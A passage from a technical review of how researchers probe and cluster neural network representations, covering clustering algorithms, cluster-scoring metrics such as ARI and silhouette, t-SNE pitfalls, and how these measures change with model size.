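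Extra probe capacity seems a poor explanation for the fall in error with model size. Replacing the last-token probe's linear classifier with a neural network of 256 hidden units lowered AUROC by an average of only 0.001 across 13 models. Depth alone doesn't explain the trend either. In three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes, the larger model's error was lower by as much as the size law predicts. Width is harder to rule out, because it predicted probe error on the truth dataset slightly better than parameter count did.

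Probe error depends on training as well as model size. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, using the last-token probe and a million truth labels. The 7B model's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released version. The 32B model's error after only 15,000 steps was 0.177, well above that of the released 7B model.

Wu and Wei's curve for the truth dataset may partly measure how many facts the models have learned rather than how clearly they represent truth. A model that has never learned which branch of the military Bruce Darnell served in cannot represent whether the statement about him is true. Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure subjects, and larger models have generally learned more facts.

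The sycophancy dataset may be a weak test of this explanation. It keeps only facts that the chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B judged correctly, but many of these could be lucky guesses, since only about 12% of the truth pairs passed the filter and a model answering yes or no at random would pass 25%. The dataset's slope is even steeper, at 0.411, which would count against the explanation if the smallest model really knew those facts.

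Merullo, Smith and colleagues, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), give some support to the knowledge explanation. They tested whether a single linear map could take a model's representation of one item to a related item, such as a country to its capital. Such maps worked reliably once the two names had appeared together in the training text roughly one to two thousand times for models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and over four thousand times for a 1-billion-parameter model. If truth probes depend on the same encodings, a larger model would do better because more of the test facts have passed its threshold. OLMo-3's training text is public, so researchers could sort the test facts by how often they occur in it and fit separate size curves to the common and rare ones.

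## Clustering representations and scoring the clusters

Clustering groups points by whichever differences contribute most to the distances between them, as in the earlier example of cooking and football. It also requires more choices than a probe does, any of which can change the result: how to scale the activations, whether to reduce their dimensions, which algorithm to use, how many clusters to look for and how to score them.

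### Preparing the activations

The researcher extracts one vector per input from a frozen model, as for a probe, and then usually centres the vectors by subtracting their mean from each. Centring does not affect k-means, because it leaves straight-line distances unchanged, but it can greatly change cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 before centring and −1 afterwards, because they then point in opposite directions.

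The scale of each dimension affects the distances between points. If one dimension of an 896-dimensional representation has a standard deviation 50 times that of the others, it contributes about 74% of the average squared distance, and the clusters will mostly reflect that dimension. A linear probe could give it a small weight, but k-means has no weights to adjust. Standardising every dimension solves this, but it gives dimensions that contain only noise as much influence as the rest. It can also fail to remove a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many dimensions, so the share of variance in the first few principal components is worth checking.

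Reducing dimensions before clustering often helps. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, clustered the representations of image models trained only on ImageNet. They compared the full vectors (768 or 2,048 dimensions) with versions reduced by principal component analysis (PCA) or by UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close. For trained models, most clustering algorithms did best after UMAP, and any number of dimensions from 5 to 200 worked about equally well. For untrained models and raw pixels, PCA was usually better. Lowe and colleagues take this as a sign that trained models place images near a curved surface with few dimensions.

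They chose these settings using ImageNet's labels and kept them for the other datasets. Tuning them on each dataset's own labels would have let those labels influence its cluster score.

### Three clustering algorithms

Suppose a model represents six inputs by the single numbers 0, 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. K-means looks for the grouping that minimises

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − m(i)‖²

where m(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains point i. With two clusters and starting centres at 0 and 1, the first round puts 0 in one cluster and everything else in the other. The centres move to 0 and 6.2, which brings the point at 1 over to the first cluster. They then move to 0.5 and 7.5, and nothing changes after that. The final clusters are {0, 1} and {6, 7, 8, 9}, with a sum of squares of 5.5.

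The result of k-means can depend on the starting centres. With the points 0, 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and three centres starting at 0, 1 and 6, k-means stops at {0}, {1} and {6, 7, 8, 9}, where the sum of squared distances is 5. Better starting centres lead to {0, 1}, {6, 7} and {8, 9}, where the sum is 1.5. Researchers therefore run k-means from many random starts and keep the clustering with the lowest sum. K-means works best on round clusters of similar spread because it treats every direction alike, and it tends to cut a long, thin cluster in two.

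The usual form of hierarchical clustering, called agglomerative, starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree, which the researcher can cut at any level. The method's assumptions about cluster shape depend on how it measures the distance between clusters. Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the k-means sum of squares, so like k-means it favours compact, round clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between the two closest members, which lets it follow a long or curved cluster, but a few stray points can then join two clusters that should be separate. Hierarchical clustering has no random start, but standard implementations need memory that grows with the square of the number of points.

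Density-peak clustering makes weaker assumptions about shape. It treats a cluster as a region where points are dense, surrounded by a region where they are sparser. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, applies it to image classifiers, first estimating the density at each point:

ρᵢ = k / (N ω rᵢᵈ)

N is the number of points, rᵢ is the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour, and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The exponent d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. It was typically between 10 and 100, even in layers with around 100,000 activations.

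A point is a peak if it is denser than all its k nearest neighbours and isn't among the k nearest neighbours of any denser point. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour, so the assignments run uphill. Some peaks are only sampling noise. To remove them, the algorithm finds the saddle between two clusters, which is the densest point on their border, and merges the clusters if

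log ρ(peak) − log ρ(saddle) < 2Z √(e²(peak) + e²(saddle)), where e = √((4k + 2) / (k(k − 1)))

Z sets how strict the test is. With Doimo's k of 30 and a Z of 1, a peak has to be about 2.9 times as dense as the saddle to count as a separate cluster.

The researcher doesn't set the number of clusters directly, but k, Z and d influence it. With k fixed, doubling the estimate of the intrinsic dimension d doubles every difference in log density, so more peaks pass the test. An error in this estimate could therefore look like a difference in how two models organise the same inputs.

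The heights of the saddles also show which clusters are most alike. In ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers, Doimo found two peaks at layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for the final classes appeared only from around layer 140. A score for layer 97 would therefore depend heavily on whether the reference labels were the two broad groups or the 300 categories in the dataset.

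### Scoring clusters against known classes

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) works on pairs of points. A clustering and a set of known classes agree on a pair if both put its points together or both put them apart. The index is

ARI = (agreements − agreements expected by chance) / (number of pairs − agreements expected by chance)

Suppose the points at 0, 1 and 6 belong to class A and those at 7, 8 and 9 to class B. In order, the class labels are AAABBB and the k-means cluster labels are 112222. Of the 15 pairs, four are together in both groupings and six are apart in both, so the groupings agree on ten.

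Chance agreement depends on group sizes. Six pairs share a class and seven share a cluster, so random assignments with the same group sizes would, on average, leave 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs together in both and 9 × 8 / 15 = 4.8 pairs apart in both. The expected total is 7.6, so the ARI is (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6), or about 0.32.

The ARI is low, yet a linear probe with a threshold at 6.5 classifies all six points correctly. K-means puts the boundary in the widest gap, between 1 and 6, while the probe can put it wherever the labels change. So a low ARI is not evidence that a label is hard to decode.

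A score of 0.32 is also not good evidence of a match when there are so few points. The score is the same whenever the two points in the smaller cluster share a class, which is true of 6 of the 15 possible pairs, so random assignment would reach it 40% of the time.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures agreement in bits. If U is the class and V the cluster,

NMI = I(U; V) / ½(H(U) + H(V))

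where H is uncertainty and I is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the class. NMI tends to rise as the number of clusters grows, even if the extra clusters are meaningless. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects this by subtracting the value of I expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator.

The silhouette score needs no classes. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point scores

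s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette is the average over all points. It lies between −1 and 1, with values near 0 for clusters that overlap. A point alone in its cluster scores 0. On the six points, the measures give very different rankings:

| Grouping | ARI | NMI | AMI | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes: {0, 1, 6}, {7, 8, 9} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| K-means, two clusters: {0, 1}, {6, 7, 8, 9} | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
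| K-means, three clusters: {0, 1}, {6, 7}, {8, 9} | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Every point alone | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

NMI rises when k-means goes from two clusters to three, and rises again when every point is its own cluster, even though that last grouping doesn't show which points belong together. ARI and AMI fall. The silhouette score is higher for the two k-means clusters than for the true classes because it measures how compact and well separated the groups are.

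A common way to choose the number of clusters is to try several values and keep the one with the highest silhouette, which here is two. The k-means sum of squares isn't enough to choose the number, because its minimum never rises as clusters are added. Another option is to use the number of known classes, as Lowe and colleagues did for k-means. This is reasonable when testing whether clusters match those classes, but it gives the algorithm some information from the labels.

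ARI can also compare two runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds. The two three-cluster results above have an ARI of only 0.24, so a score based on one of them would be unreliable. A difference in score between two models means little if scores from repeated runs on one model differ by as much. Lowe and colleagues used a single seed for their final experiments, so gaps of a point or two between their models could be noise, although averaging over six clustering methods should reduce that noise.

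### Distances in wide representations

In a wide representation, all points can be almost equally far apart even if a linear probe separates the classes well. In the earlier example, two classes differ by two standard deviations along one direction, with equal noise in every direction. Given enough labels, a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.92 at any width. But at a width of 3,584, the typical distance is about 84.66 between points of the same class and 84.69 between points of different classes. With the true classes as clusters, the silhouette is about 0.0003 at this width and about 0.001 at a width of 896.

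The wider model appears to have worse clusters, although its classes are just as easy to separate along the right direction. The effect is smaller in real activations, which have far fewer effective dimensions than this, but it is still a good reason not to compare raw silhouettes across widths. Reducing every model's activations to the same number of dimensions first removes part of the problem.

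### Measures that start from known classes

Some measures use no clustering algorithm and instead measure how tightly the known classes cluster. Several come from research on neural collapse, a pattern that appears in a classifier's last layer when training continues well after it has stopped making errors on the training data. Wu and Papyan (2024) list four properties of neural collapse in *Linguistic Collapse*. Representations of the same class shrink towards their class mean. The class means, once centred, become equally long and separated by equal angles. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means. The classifier comes to pick the class with the nearest mean.

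The measure for the first property is a ratio of within-class to between-class spread, which falls towards zero as the classes tighten. The original version is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of points around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their overall mean, C is the number of classes and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Many later studies prefer a version that compares two classes at a time:

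(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average squared distances of each class's points from its mean. Wu and Papyan use a variant that also divides by a further power of the distance between the means, which gives more weight to pairs of classes that are easily confused. They apply it to language models of different sizes by treating each possible next token as a class.

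The two versions can change differently as models get wider. For the pair of classes above, the original measure is 0.5 at any width, because it counts only the noise along directions in which the class means differ. The pairwise version counts noise in every dimension, so it rises from 224 at a width of 896 to 896 at a width of 3,584. A study that finds looser classes in a wider model should therefore state which version it used, and also whether it centred the vectors. Wu and Papyan mention an earlier finding that the within-to-between ratio of word embeddings rises with depth, which seems to contradict neural collapse. They note that the earlier work had not centred its class means.

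Zhou and Srikumar (2021) wanted a measure closer to what a classifier needs. They had found that the accuracy of one type of classifier could vary by as much as 8% between training runs on the same representations. Their method, *DIRECTPROBE*, starts with every labelled example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two clusters that share a label. It allows a merge only if the new cluster's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points, doesn't overlap the hull of any cluster with a different label. A solver checks for overlap by searching for a flat surface with one cluster on each side.

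On the six points, DirectProbe ends with two clusters, {0, 1, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, matching the two labels. If the points at 6 and 7 swapped labels, it would stop at four clusters, {0, 1}, {6}, {7} and {8, 9}. When there are as many clusters as labels, a flat surface can separate any two labels. This nearly means that a linear classifier can fit the training data, though with three or more labels a single multi-class probe may still fail.

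Zhou and Srikumar tested this on part-of-speech tagging with 17 labels. DirectProbe found 17 clusters for four of the five models, and linear classifiers fitted the training data perfectly for those four. It found 1,487 clusters for RoBERTa-large, but a linear classifier still reached 99.97% training accuracy. The cluster count therefore detects even a slight departure from a perfect linear fit, but it is a poor guide to the size of that departure.

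The cluster count has the same weakness as training accuracy in wide models. On the 5,000 randomly labelled examples considered earlier, DirectProbe would almost certainly return two clusters for Qwen2.5-7B and more than two for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The distances between DirectProbe's clusters are more informative than the number of clusters. Zhou and Srikumar measured the gap between the hulls of differently labelled clusters in the last layer of BERT-base. For a task on relations between nouns, they divided the range of gaps into three equal parts. The part with the smallest gaps contained 20 of the 45 label pairs, and these accounted for 93% of the best classifier's mistakes. Fine-tuning widened the smallest gap in that task from 0.42 to 4.73 and raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.0%. However, comparisons between models need a common scale, because multiplying all activations by ten would widen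 every gap tenfold without making the classes easier to separate.

### t-SNE and UMAP pictures

Many papers present clusters as a two-dimensional picture, often made with t-SNE. For each point i, t-SNE converts the distances to other points into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−dᵢₘ² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all m ≠ i

It sets σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, then moves dots around the page until their closeness reproduces these probabilities as well as possible.

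Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property to prove that a t-SNE picture can't reveal how well separated the original clusters are. For example, moving each of the six points about 71 units along its own extra dimension adds 10,000 to every squared distance. The silhouette of the two k-means clusters falls from 0.79 to about 0.002, but the possible t-SNE pictures stay the same.

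Bergam and colleagues did something similar with measurements of 2,638 cells. They built an "impostor" dataset that had much weaker clusters but produced almost the same picture as the original. They also produced very different pictures from sets of 200 points in which all the squared distances between points were equal to within about 1%. In another test, adding a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the clusters in the picture.

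These are deliberately constructed cases, and other researchers have proved that t-SNE does show clusters that are round and well separated. The impostor also kept the order of the distances, so each point had the same nearest neighbours as before. A picture can therefore give some information about which points are neighbours, but the white space between groups is not evidence of a gap in the representation. The picture also depends on the settings. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) reports that raising t-SNE's exaggeration parameter emphasises connections between clusters, lowering it makes the clusters look more distinct, and one setting gives pictures much like UMAP's.

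### Clustering unseen image datasets

A silhouette computed after UMAP can be useful, which is surprising given these problems. Lowe and colleagues tested one supervised training method and four self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. They used six methods to cluster 26 datasets, ranging from ImageNet to faces, textures and tumour tissue, and scored the results by AMI. They preferred AMI to ARI because many of the datasets have classes of very unequal size, but ARI showed the same trends.

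Hierarchical clustering with the number of classes given did best by a small margin. HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that labels isolated points as noise, did worst when the noise points counted as a cluster. It did best when Lowe and colleagues left those points out, but it often labelled half the dataset as noise.

On datasets close to ImageNet, self-supervised models scored on average 9.8 percentage points lower than supervised models, excluding one method that needs fine-tuning to classify whole images. On the datasets least like ImageNet, they scored 4.1 points higher. Fine-tuning the self-supervised models on ImageNet's labels raised their scores by 11.1 points on the datasets close to ImageNet and lowered them by 5.8 points on those least like it.

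Clusters with a low score sometimes still grouped images by a shared property. For photographs of house numbers, no model's average AMI with the digits exceeded 12%, but the silhouettes were similar to those of other datasets. Lowe and colleagues looked at the clusters and found that they followed the colour and font of the digits more than their identity. On a set of artworks, the clusters of a supervised model had an AMI of 34% with the object shown and 19% with the art form, such as origami or graffiti. For DINO, a self-supervised model with the same architecture, the figures were 18% and 24%.

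Across models and datasets, silhouette and AMI were strongly correlated, and more so when the silhouette was computed on a 50-dimensional UMAP reduction than on the original space. Lowe and colleagues conclude that the silhouette can stand in for AMI when there are no labels. This is compatible with the t-SNE proofs, which show what can happen with constructed data, because the correlation is a tendency observed in real image representations. The UMAP silhouette may exaggerate the separation between clusters and still rank the results in roughly the right order.

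But the correlation pools all the datasets, so it may partly reflect that some datasets are easier to cluster than others. Choosing between two models for one dataset is a harder test. Supervised models had the highest silhouettes by 0.25 to 0.3, and if that lead also held on the least familiar datasets, choosing by silhouette would have favoured the wrong kind of model there. The relationship also did not hold for untrained networks, and it may not hold partway through training. Lowe and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample to check the silhouette against AMI before relying on it.

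## What cluster scores show as models grow, and where probes disagree

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, to test whether larger models form tighter clusters. The models' widths ranged from 64 to 1,024 and their depths from 1 to 12 layers. The training data was TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated with a vocabulary of about 1,500 words a child might know. Each of the 29,233 distinct tokens in the stories was a class, so the representation of a passage belonged to the class "dog" if the next token was "dog".

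Complete neural collapse was impossible in these models, so Wu and Papyan looked for partial progress towards it. Class means can all be equally far apart only if the number of classes is at most the model's width plus one. That limit is 1,025 for the widest models, and they had more classes than that. Similar passages also continue in different ways. For example, over half of the training sequences open with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those have a comma next.

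Within-class spread fell sharply as the models grew, more with width than with depth. Models with less spread had lower validation loss, meaning they predicted unseen stories better. In larger models, the class means were also spaced more evenly around a sphere, and the model's predictions more often matched those of a simple rule that picks the class with the nearest mean.

The fall in spread is hard to interpret because the measure depends on vector length. It divides the squared spread within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so doubling every vector would cut it to a quarter without making the classes any tighter relative to the gaps between them. Wu and Papyan also report that class means got longer with width and only slightly longer with depth, which matches the pattern in the spread. Longer vectors probably explain some of the fall. They can't explain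 the growing agreement with the nearest-mean rule, since doubling every vector leaves both predictions unchanged.

### Models of the same size

Loss and most of these measures improve with size, so the correlation across 230 models could be due to size alone. To control for size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one model, with two layers and a width of 768, that differed only in their random seed. They correlated each measure with validation loss across the copies and compared the result with the correlations from 10,000 random pairings of the same values.

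| Measure | R² with validation loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class spread | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even placement of class means on a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of class means with output weights | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Evenness of that alignment across classes | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

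Five of the seven p-values are below 0.05, but only three meet the stricter threshold of about 0.007 that is more appropriate because there are seven tests. Within-class spread, the measure closest to what most people mean by tight clusters, does not meet it. Its correlation with loss has a magnitude of about 0.44, and with 21 models the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.73.

The table also shows that a correlation across sizes can be misleading. The evenness of alignment improved with size and tracked loss across the 230 models, but it had no relation to loss among the 21 copies. Alignment itself tracked loss among the copies but not across the 230 models.

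The three measures that pass the stricter test are decent evidence that geometry and loss are connected by more than size. But the connection may be nearly automatic, because the classes are the tokens the model learns to predict, and the last layer's vectors feed directly into that prediction. A copy that gives the right token a higher probability will tend to place its vectors closer to that token's output weights and further from those of other tokens. The copies were also small and trained for a single pass through the data, and Wu and Papyan measured performance only by loss on more stories of the same kind.

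### Task clusters during instruction training

Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, looked for clusters matching labels that the model never sees. They invented tasks, each a random table pairing input symbols with output symbols. Each task had many instructions, which were strings of symbols, each generated from one of several quite different patterns. Many tasks shared inputs, so the model had to work out from the instruction which table to use.

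Wu and Varshney trained a six-layer transformer on these tasks and ran k-means on its representations of the input symbol throughout training. The match between clusters and tasks rose steadily and began to level off close to the point of best validation accuracy. By late in training, the F1 score, another measure of agreement with known classes, was over 0.9 on the training examples, which included difficult cases where changing one word of an instruction changed the task. The model answered almost nothing correctly for the first few passes through the data and then improved abruptly. They suggest that it learned to tell the tasks apart before it learned to solve them.

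The pattern was similar in models with widths of 32 and 2,048. The scores are probably inflated, because Wu and Varshney reduced the vectors with t-SNE before clustering whenever this improved the match with the labels.

They also tested pretrained models on real instructions in three categories: knowledge, linguistic tasks and translation. The ARI was 0.87 for LLaMA-7B and 0.86 for LLaMA-13B, so nearly doubling the size brought no gain. The scores had little room to rise, because there were only three categories and each model's score came from the layer where it was highest. GPT-J-6B, an older model about as large as LLaMA-7B, reached only 0.70, so differences in training mattered more here than size.

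The effect of instruction tuning on GPT-J's clustering depends on the labels used to measure it. Tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, raised the model's ARI for the three categories to 0.75. But it lowered the match with finer labels, which combined the wording of the instruction with the input and output, from 0.35 to 0.08.

### Answer clusters in few-shot and fine-tuned models

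Two models can answer equally well even when their internal representations of the questions cluster very differently. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 school and professional subjects. They gave a model each question with no examples, with up to five worked examples, or after fine-tuning the model to about the accuracy it had with five examples. They then applied density-peak clustering to the representations of the prompt's last token at every layer.

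In the later layers, they compared the clusters with the correct answers (A, B, C or D). A model's mistakes limit how high this ARI can be. If the clusters matched the model's own answers exactly, and its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong letters, a model with 65% accuracy would have an ARI of only 0.28 with the correct answers. The table gives this limit for each fine-tuned model next to the approximate measured values.

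| Model | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | ARI if clusters matched the model's answers | Measured ARI, fine-tuned | Measured ARI, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.24 | 0.20 | below 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 | 0.28 | 0.25 | below 0.05 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.5 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.35–0.40 |

The fine-tuned models come close to the limit, so their clusters probably match their answers quite well at both sizes. The rise from 0.25 to 0.45 between the two Llama models may therefore reflect little more than better accuracy.

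With five examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B is about as accurate as it is after fine-tuning, but its clusters barely match the answers. In the last layers, one cluster contains 70% of the questions. In Llama-3-70B, four of the five large clusters each contain almost only questions with the same answer letter. Higher accuracy alone can't explain this closer match, because the 8B model's clusters matched the answers far less than its accuracy would allow. Llama-2-70B showed the same tendency more weakly.

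The ranking is different in the early layers, where Doimo and colleagues compared the clusters with the subjects of the questions. With five examples, the best ARI was 0.82 in the 8B model and 0.72 in the 70B one. Without examples, it was about 0.25 in both. The high scores could partly reflect shared text in the prompts. MMLU supplies only five worked examples per subject, so questions on the same subject shared most of their prompt, apart from the order of the examples.

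### Boundaries without gaps

Doimo and colleagues attribute the missing answer clusters to points lying close to the boundaries between answers. A linear classifier only needs each point to be on the correct side of a boundary, however close, while density-peak clustering needs a sparse region between the groups. As a model becomes more confident, its points move away from the boundaries and separate peaks can form.

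The difference can be large. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means two standard deviations apart, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.92. The best linear probe classifies 84% of the points correctly, but the combined density has a single peak, because two such distributions form separate peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

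Even when the density has two peaks, the clustering algorithm separates them only if the dip between them passes its significance test. At a separation of three standard deviations, a linear probe is 93% accurate, but each peak is only about 1.6 times as dense as the dip. With the settings that Doimo and colleagues used, the algorithm would merge the two peaks into one cluster. The probe does better because it is trained on labels, so it can find the boundary between the classes even if the points are as dense there as elsewhere, while the clustering algorithm uses only density.

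If the separation grew smoothly from two to five standard deviations across a model family, probe accuracy would rise gradually from 84% to 99%, but the number of clusters would jump from one to two at some point. A sudden rise in ARI between two sizes, such as the one in the Llama 3 models, may therefore come from a gradual change in the representations.

### Probe accuracy and ARI layer by layer

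Doimo compared linear probes and clusters directly, using 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. At each layer of ResNet152 and of a vision transformer, he trained a probe on five-sixths of the images and tested it on the rest. He then compared the probe's accuracy with the ARI of density-peak clusters, both for the 300 classes and for the broad division into animals and objects.

Probe accuracy rose almost linearly with depth in both networks. The ARI for the 300 classes stayed near zero through most of ResNet152 and then climbed within a few layers of the output:

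| Layer of ResNet152 | Average share of the 30 nearest neighbours in the same class | ARI with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 | 0.83 | 0.6 |

At layer 148, half of an image's nearest neighbours already belong to its class, but the ARI is only 0.12. Images of the same class become neighbours before the groups are far enough apart to count as separate peaks. A score based on nearest neighbours would therefore show the grouping by class earlier than ARI does.

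Clusters appeared earlier in the vision transformer than in ResNet152. For the 300 classes, the ARI began to rise around block 13, while probe accuracy kept improving until about block 18. For animals and objects, the ARI began to rise around block 7, and probe accuracy improved until about block 11. So clusters don't always lag behind the probe, and where they first appear depends on the architecture as well as the labels.

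ARI can also change for reasons that hardly affect a probe. In VGG19, another image classifier, a pooling step brought the animal and object clusters closer together without mixing their members, so the algorithm merged them and the ARI fell. At the vision transformer's output, the algorithm found 605 clusters for 300 classes. Many were fairly pure, but ARI penalises splitting a class into several clusters, so the score was only about 0.55. ResNet152 scored about the same with 354 clusters that mixed the classes more.

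The ARI was close to zero in every layer of the pixel-predicting transformer that Chen and colleagues trained without labels. But around layer 20, about 35% of an image's nearest neighbours shared its class, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance.

### Layers and objectives that suit probes but not clusters

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, found similar disagreements when they changed how a network was trained. They used BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that groups ImageNet classes into a hierarchy by appearance. One benchmark has 13 broad classes, each containing four narrower classes. They trained networks on only the broad labels, then clustered the images within each broad class and checked whether the clusters matched the narrower classes. They measured the match with AMI and purity, which is the share of images that belong to the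 most common class in their cluster.

In a ResNet-50, a linear probe's accuracy on the narrower classes rose at almost every layer. The cluster scores also tended to rise with depth, but they varied much more between neighbouring layers. A layer chosen for its probe accuracy can therefore have worse clusters than the layer next to it.

The training objective can matter in the same way. Nguyen and Kornblith used ImageNet models trained with nine loss functions and forms of regularisation to cluster four other datasets. An earlier study had found that linear classifiers did best on features from plain softmax cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. For clustering, several alternatives did better, including a sigmoid loss and dropout, and the difference was clearest on photographs of cat and dog breeds. Squared error, however, gave the worst clusters and also poor results with linear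 classifiers.

The training labels had a larger effect. When Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the narrower classes to the broad ones at random, the clusters matched the narrower classes much better. Their explanation is that a network can recognise four breeds of dog as "dog" by what they have in common, without separating the breeds. If a broad class combines a dog, a boat and two other unrelated things, the simplest solution may be to learn separate features for each. Two models can therefore differ in cluster score because their training labels grouped things differently, regardless of size.

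Models can also get the same score with different clusters. Three training runs of VGG-16 had nearly identical AMI profiles across their layers, but their clusters were very different, with a low ARI between runs in most layers. A small and a large model with the same AMI with the known classes may also group the images quite differently, which is easy to check by comparing their clusters directly.

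### When larger models seem to cluster less

A few results suggest that clusters get less distinct as models grow. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, compared DistilGPT2, base GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. In a t-SNE plot of prompts for four tasks, GPT-2 Medium, the largest model, had the highest task accuracy but not the most distinct clusters. They suggest that larger models may represent tasks more abstractly, which a two-dimensional plot can't show well.

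In their second t-SNE picture, unlike the first, the largest model has the clearest clusters. Both pictures use the average of the last layer's vectors, but the second covers three tasks instead of four and uses a slightly different setting for the number of neighbours. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show how well separated the original clusters were, so the choice of prompts and settings is the more likely explanation for the difference.

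The probe results are not much clearer. Raja and Vats describe a consistent improvement with size, but probe accuracies from the smallest model to the largest were 67%, 60% and 73%. DistilGPT2 also differs from the others in more than size, because it was trained partly to imitate a larger GPT-2 model. These experiments do not establish whether GPT-2's task clusters get stronger or weaker with size.

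The other case has more data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) clustered 780,000 tokens in context from Pythia's training data, using susceptibilities instead of activations. A susceptibility estimates how a component of the model, such as an attention head, would respond if a particular token in a particular context were slightly more common in the training data. The paper estimates it by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones and measuring how the component's effect on overall loss varies with the loss on that token.

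Each point was linked to its nearest neighbours, and a search for groups with few links to the outside found 510 clusters in the 14-million-parameter model. Most were easy to interpret. One contained opening brackets before the options of multiple-choice questions, and another contained variable names after a multiplication sign. The search found fewer clusters in the larger models.

| Pythia model | Components measured | Clusters found |
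|---|---|---|
| 14M | 32 | 510 |
| 31M | 56 | 358 |
| 70M | 56 | 254 |
| 160M | 158 | 311 |
| 410M | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4B | 410 | 249 |

Gordon and colleagues offer several possible reasons: weights are harder to sample in larger models, distances become noisier when the vectors have more dimensions, and a larger model may respond to so many patterns that the groups blur together. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because the 31M and 70M models have the same number of components but differ by 104 clusters.

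Sampling looks like a strong candidate for explaining why the larger models had fewer clusters. Gordon and colleagues took 400 samples at every size, although the largest model has about a hundred times as many weights as the smallest. When they replaced their more careful sampling of the 14M model with plain random noise, the number of clusters fell from 510 to 288. Measuring the same model less well can therefore lower the count almost as much as moving to the larger models did. The number of tokens may also matter, because the algorithm ignores groups of fewer than 20. If a model divides the same text into finer patterns, some of them could be too small to count.

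The 510 clusters found in the 14M model persisted in the larger models. Gordon and colleagues measured how many of each cluster's links led outside it, and the clusters remained clearly better separated than random groups at every size up to 1.4B. The falling cluster count is therefore weak evidence that larger models have less structure. A fairer test would increase the number of samples at each size until the count stopped changing.

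### Grouping test questions to forecast a score

Clustering can also help predict a larger model's performance without using any representations. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, clustered test questions by how often models of different sizes answered them correctly. Because these clusters describe behaviour, two questions whose pass rates rise in the same way can share a cluster even if the model represents them very differently.

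Xu and colleagues wanted to forecast the benchmark scores of a 70-billion-parameter model from eight smaller ones, the smallest with 122 million parameters. All nine used the same architecture and mix of training data. Each small model answered every question 100 times, and its share of correct answers became one entry in that question's vector. A vector of (0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, …) describes a hard question that models begin to answer correctly as they grow, and (0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, …) describes one that even the smallest model usually gets right. They set aside questions that no small model ever answered correctly, because the data don't show when a larger model would begin to solve them.

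They grouped the remaining vectors with a version of MeanShift, an algorithm that moves each centre towards the densest nearby region. After each round they removed points too far from their centre, broke up clusters with fewer than ten questions, and clustered the leftovers again. This keeps the clusters tight without fixing their number in advance. For each cluster they then fitted accuracy as a function of training computation, C:

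y(C) = g + (1 − g) e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here g is the score from guessing, a and b control how accuracy rises, and c sets how far below 100% it levels off.

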